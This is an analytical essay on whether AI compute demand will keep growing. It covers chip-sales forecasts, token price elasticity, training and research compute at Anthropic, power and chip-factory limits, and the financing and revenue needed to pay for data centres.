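Forecasts of AI chip sales have mostly been too low. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, predicted that the market for AI accelerators in data centres would grow from about $30 billion that year to more than $150 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was about $194 billion in the year to January 2026, and chips made up more than four fifths of it in the first three quarters, according to Epoch AI. Su's forecast was too low even though AMD sells these chips, which gave her a reason to be optimistic.

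Forecasts of capital spending have followed the same pattern. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites late-2025 forecasts that the four largest US cloud companies would spend more than $500 billion in 2026. The companies' plans later reached about $700 billion. In April 2026, Chatterjee expected cloud companies' data-centre spending to grow 63% in 2026 and 40% in 2027. Five months later, JPMorgan forecast growth of 110% and 69% for the seven firms. The two forecasts cover different firms and kinds of spending, so only the direction of the change is informative.

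Chip counts by product are even harder to forecast. In 2025 JPMorgan expected Nvidia to ship 1.8 million Blackwell chips and 5.7 million Rubin chips in 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025). The bank later raised its 2026 Blackwell estimate to 8.9 million.

A better estimate of elasticity would have done little to improve any of these forecasts. Huber and Mills misjudged the power per machine, the laboratory misjudged efficiency, and the chip forecasters underestimated how quickly new products would attract users and investors. A run of forecasts that were too low is also weak evidence that the next one will be too low. Forecasters raise their estimates during a boom, and forecasts of internet traffic were far too high by the time the fibre companies ran out of money.

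### A projection with prices falling 70% a year

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI falls about 70% a year. If the whole fall comes from using less computation per token, and GPU rents stay the same, then h in the formula for total computation is multiplied by 0.3 each year. The price fall alone then multiplies total computation by 0.3^(1−ε) each year.

The table uses an elasticity of 1.1, which is the estimate that Demirer and colleagues prefer, and elasticities of 0.7 and 1.5, which are the ends of its confidence interval. The last two columns show how much demand has to grow for reasons other than price, such as better models or more users, to double or triple computation in a year.

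| ε | Computation from price alone, one year | Four years | Other growth needed to double | Other growth needed to triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 0.70 | × 0.24 | × 2.9 | × 4.3 |
| 1.1 | × 1.13 | × 1.6 | × 1.8 | × 2.7 |
| 1.5 | × 1.83 | × 11 | × 1.1 | × 1.6 |

Cheaper tokens alone do not produce the growth that Epoch AI expects, even at an elasticity of 1.5. At an elasticity of 1.1, demand at unchanged prices would have to grow 2.7-fold every year to match that forecast. It may have grown about that fast recently, since Bain's figures for 2025 imply that, at the same elasticity, causes other than price raised demand 2.6-fold. But Bain counted tokens, and many of the added tokens were probably repeated text that needed little computation.

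The elasticity of the whole market is probably below 1.1. At an elasticity of 0.7, efficiency gains would cut computation by three quarters over four years if nothing else changed. New uses would have to grow more than fourfold each year for computation to reach the forecast.

Cheaper hardware reduces the other growth needed for a tripling. If 30% more computation per dollar accounts for part of the 70% fall, every figure in the second column is 1.3 times as high, and the other growth needed falls to 3.3, 2.0 and 1.3. But GPU rents rose for much of 2026, so AI companies did not get that saving on newly rented capacity.

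### Training and research inside AI companies

The projection covers only the computation used to serve customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that the company estimated less than a third of it went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development.

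Suppose a developer uses 30% of its computation to serve customers and 70% for research. If computation per token falls 70%, the elasticity is 0.7 and research computation stays the same, serving customers takes 21% of the old total, so the developer needs only 9% less computation. At an elasticity of 1.5, it needs 25% more. Because of the research share, token prices change the developer's total computation by only about a third as much, in percentage terms, as they change its computation for customers. Anthropic isn't typical of the whole market, though. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommendation systems, such as Instagram's, used some of the remainder.

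Developers keep training because their models lose customers quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the best new models on OpenRouter lose half their share of revenue within twelve weeks of their launch period. Newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounts for almost none of the loss. A company that stopped training to save money would soon have little to sell, even if its tokens were cheap. Large firms probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do.

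Cheaper hardware might still affect how much training developers do. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that chooses the size of its language model to maximize profit. If computation is the only limit, cheaper hardware leads the company to train a larger model on more text. In the middle version of the theory, spending on training rises roughly in proportion to hardware efficiency, so computation rises roughly with the square of efficiency. If the company has run out of text, cheaper hardware does not change the best model size, and the company pays less. Hao and Merrill find that current training budgets are larger than the middle version of their theory would justify. They also assume a monopoly, so their model leaves out the competition that Zhang and colleagues measured.

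Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, puts the reduction at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that only wanted to match last year's model would need about 83% less computation to train it.

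On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do, although compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

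An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40% of that, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had more than a million H100s' worth of chips at the end of 2025, enough to finish such a run in about three days. Even ten such runs would account for only a sixth of the company's compute bill for half a year. Most research compute must therefore go to experiments, abandoned runs and other work that never becomes a product.

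This makes it hard to predict hardware purchases from the size of training runs. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, yet its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's threefold (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That resembles Jevons's furnaces, since researchers now learn more per dollar from each experiment and run more experiments. But Anthropic's revenue and access to investors' money also grew enormously over the same period, which would have let it buy more chips even without the efficiency gains.

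AI that helps with research could increase this demand. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI agents. If agents double research labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. If compute doubles as well, progress is twice as fast, so a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more chips for them. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

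### Power, chips, finance and revenue

Customers may want more computation than anyone can supply. Chatterjee expects North American data centres to add 14 GW of capacity in 2026 and 16 GW in 2027. A GB300 chip needs about 2 kilowatts of data-centre capacity, so the 16.3 million chips in JPMorgan's 2026 forecast would need 34 GW if they all needed that much. Many of them need less, some will go to other continents and some will replace old chips, but the two forecasts for 2026 are compatible only if these differences account for about 20 GW.

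The IEA warned that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres, and that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries. Chatterjee was less worried, since companies had plans for more than 140 GW at the end of 2025. However, a plan doesn't commit a company to build, and the same project may appear in several utilities' queues.

A Stanford course page argues that usable compute grows only as fast as its scarcest input, and lists energy capacity as growing 15% a year and demand as growing 310%. Compute can grow faster than 15% a year on that energy because new chips do more calculation per watt. The 310% isn't tied to any price, and customers would want much less compute at a high enough price.

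Chip factories are the tighter limit for the next year or so. JPMorgan estimated in November 2026 that cloud companies held only two to three weeks' stock of AI chips, and it expected no meaningful new capacity before early 2028, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle*. A new factory or packaging line takes two to three years to build and approve. JPMorgan's forecast of 23.3 million chips in 2027 is therefore largely a forecast of how many chips factories can make. If demand is stronger than expected, rents will rise more than shipments, and a correct forecast would be weak evidence about elasticity.

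In a September podcast that 华尔街见闻 summarised, the analysts Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg disagreed about whether demand will keep exceeding supply. Bajarin expects 2027 to be the tightest year and demand to still exceed supply by 5% to 10% in 2028, because video and long-running agents will use the new capacity. Goldberg expects a glut, because chip buyers in a shortage often place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras once deliveries speed up. He also notes that people said this time was different in each earlier boom. The subletting of 2024 makes his warning about duplicate orders credible.

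A lack of financing has not yet stopped the largest developers from expanding their compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a plan announced when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which would be repaid last. The deal shows that lenders will fund a fast-growing developer, but they wanted a supplier to carry much of the risk.

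If AI compute demand kept growing at its present rate, buyers would eventually run out of money to pay for it. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI compute and still want four times as much every year, and a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, spending would have to triple annually, reaching about $9 trillion after two years.

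Companies also need revenue to pay for this capacity. Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, or up to $10 billion a year if everything lasts five years, before electricity, staff and interest. JPMorgan estimates that a developer selling tokens could earn $20 billion to $40 billion a year from each gigawatt, compared with about $10 billion in 2025. If all 156 GW in McKinsey's forecast earned $20 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt in 2030, customers would be paying $3.1 trillion to $6.2 trillion a year, roughly 3% to 5% of today's world output. Some of that capacity will serve advertising or research instead, but companies have to fund those uses from revenue too.

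*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. According to You, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. It has also signed chip contracts worth about $800 billion, or roughly twelve years of revenue at that rate. If the elasticity of demand for its tokens is below 1, each price cut reduces revenue unless demand grows for other reasons, but its contract payments stay the same.
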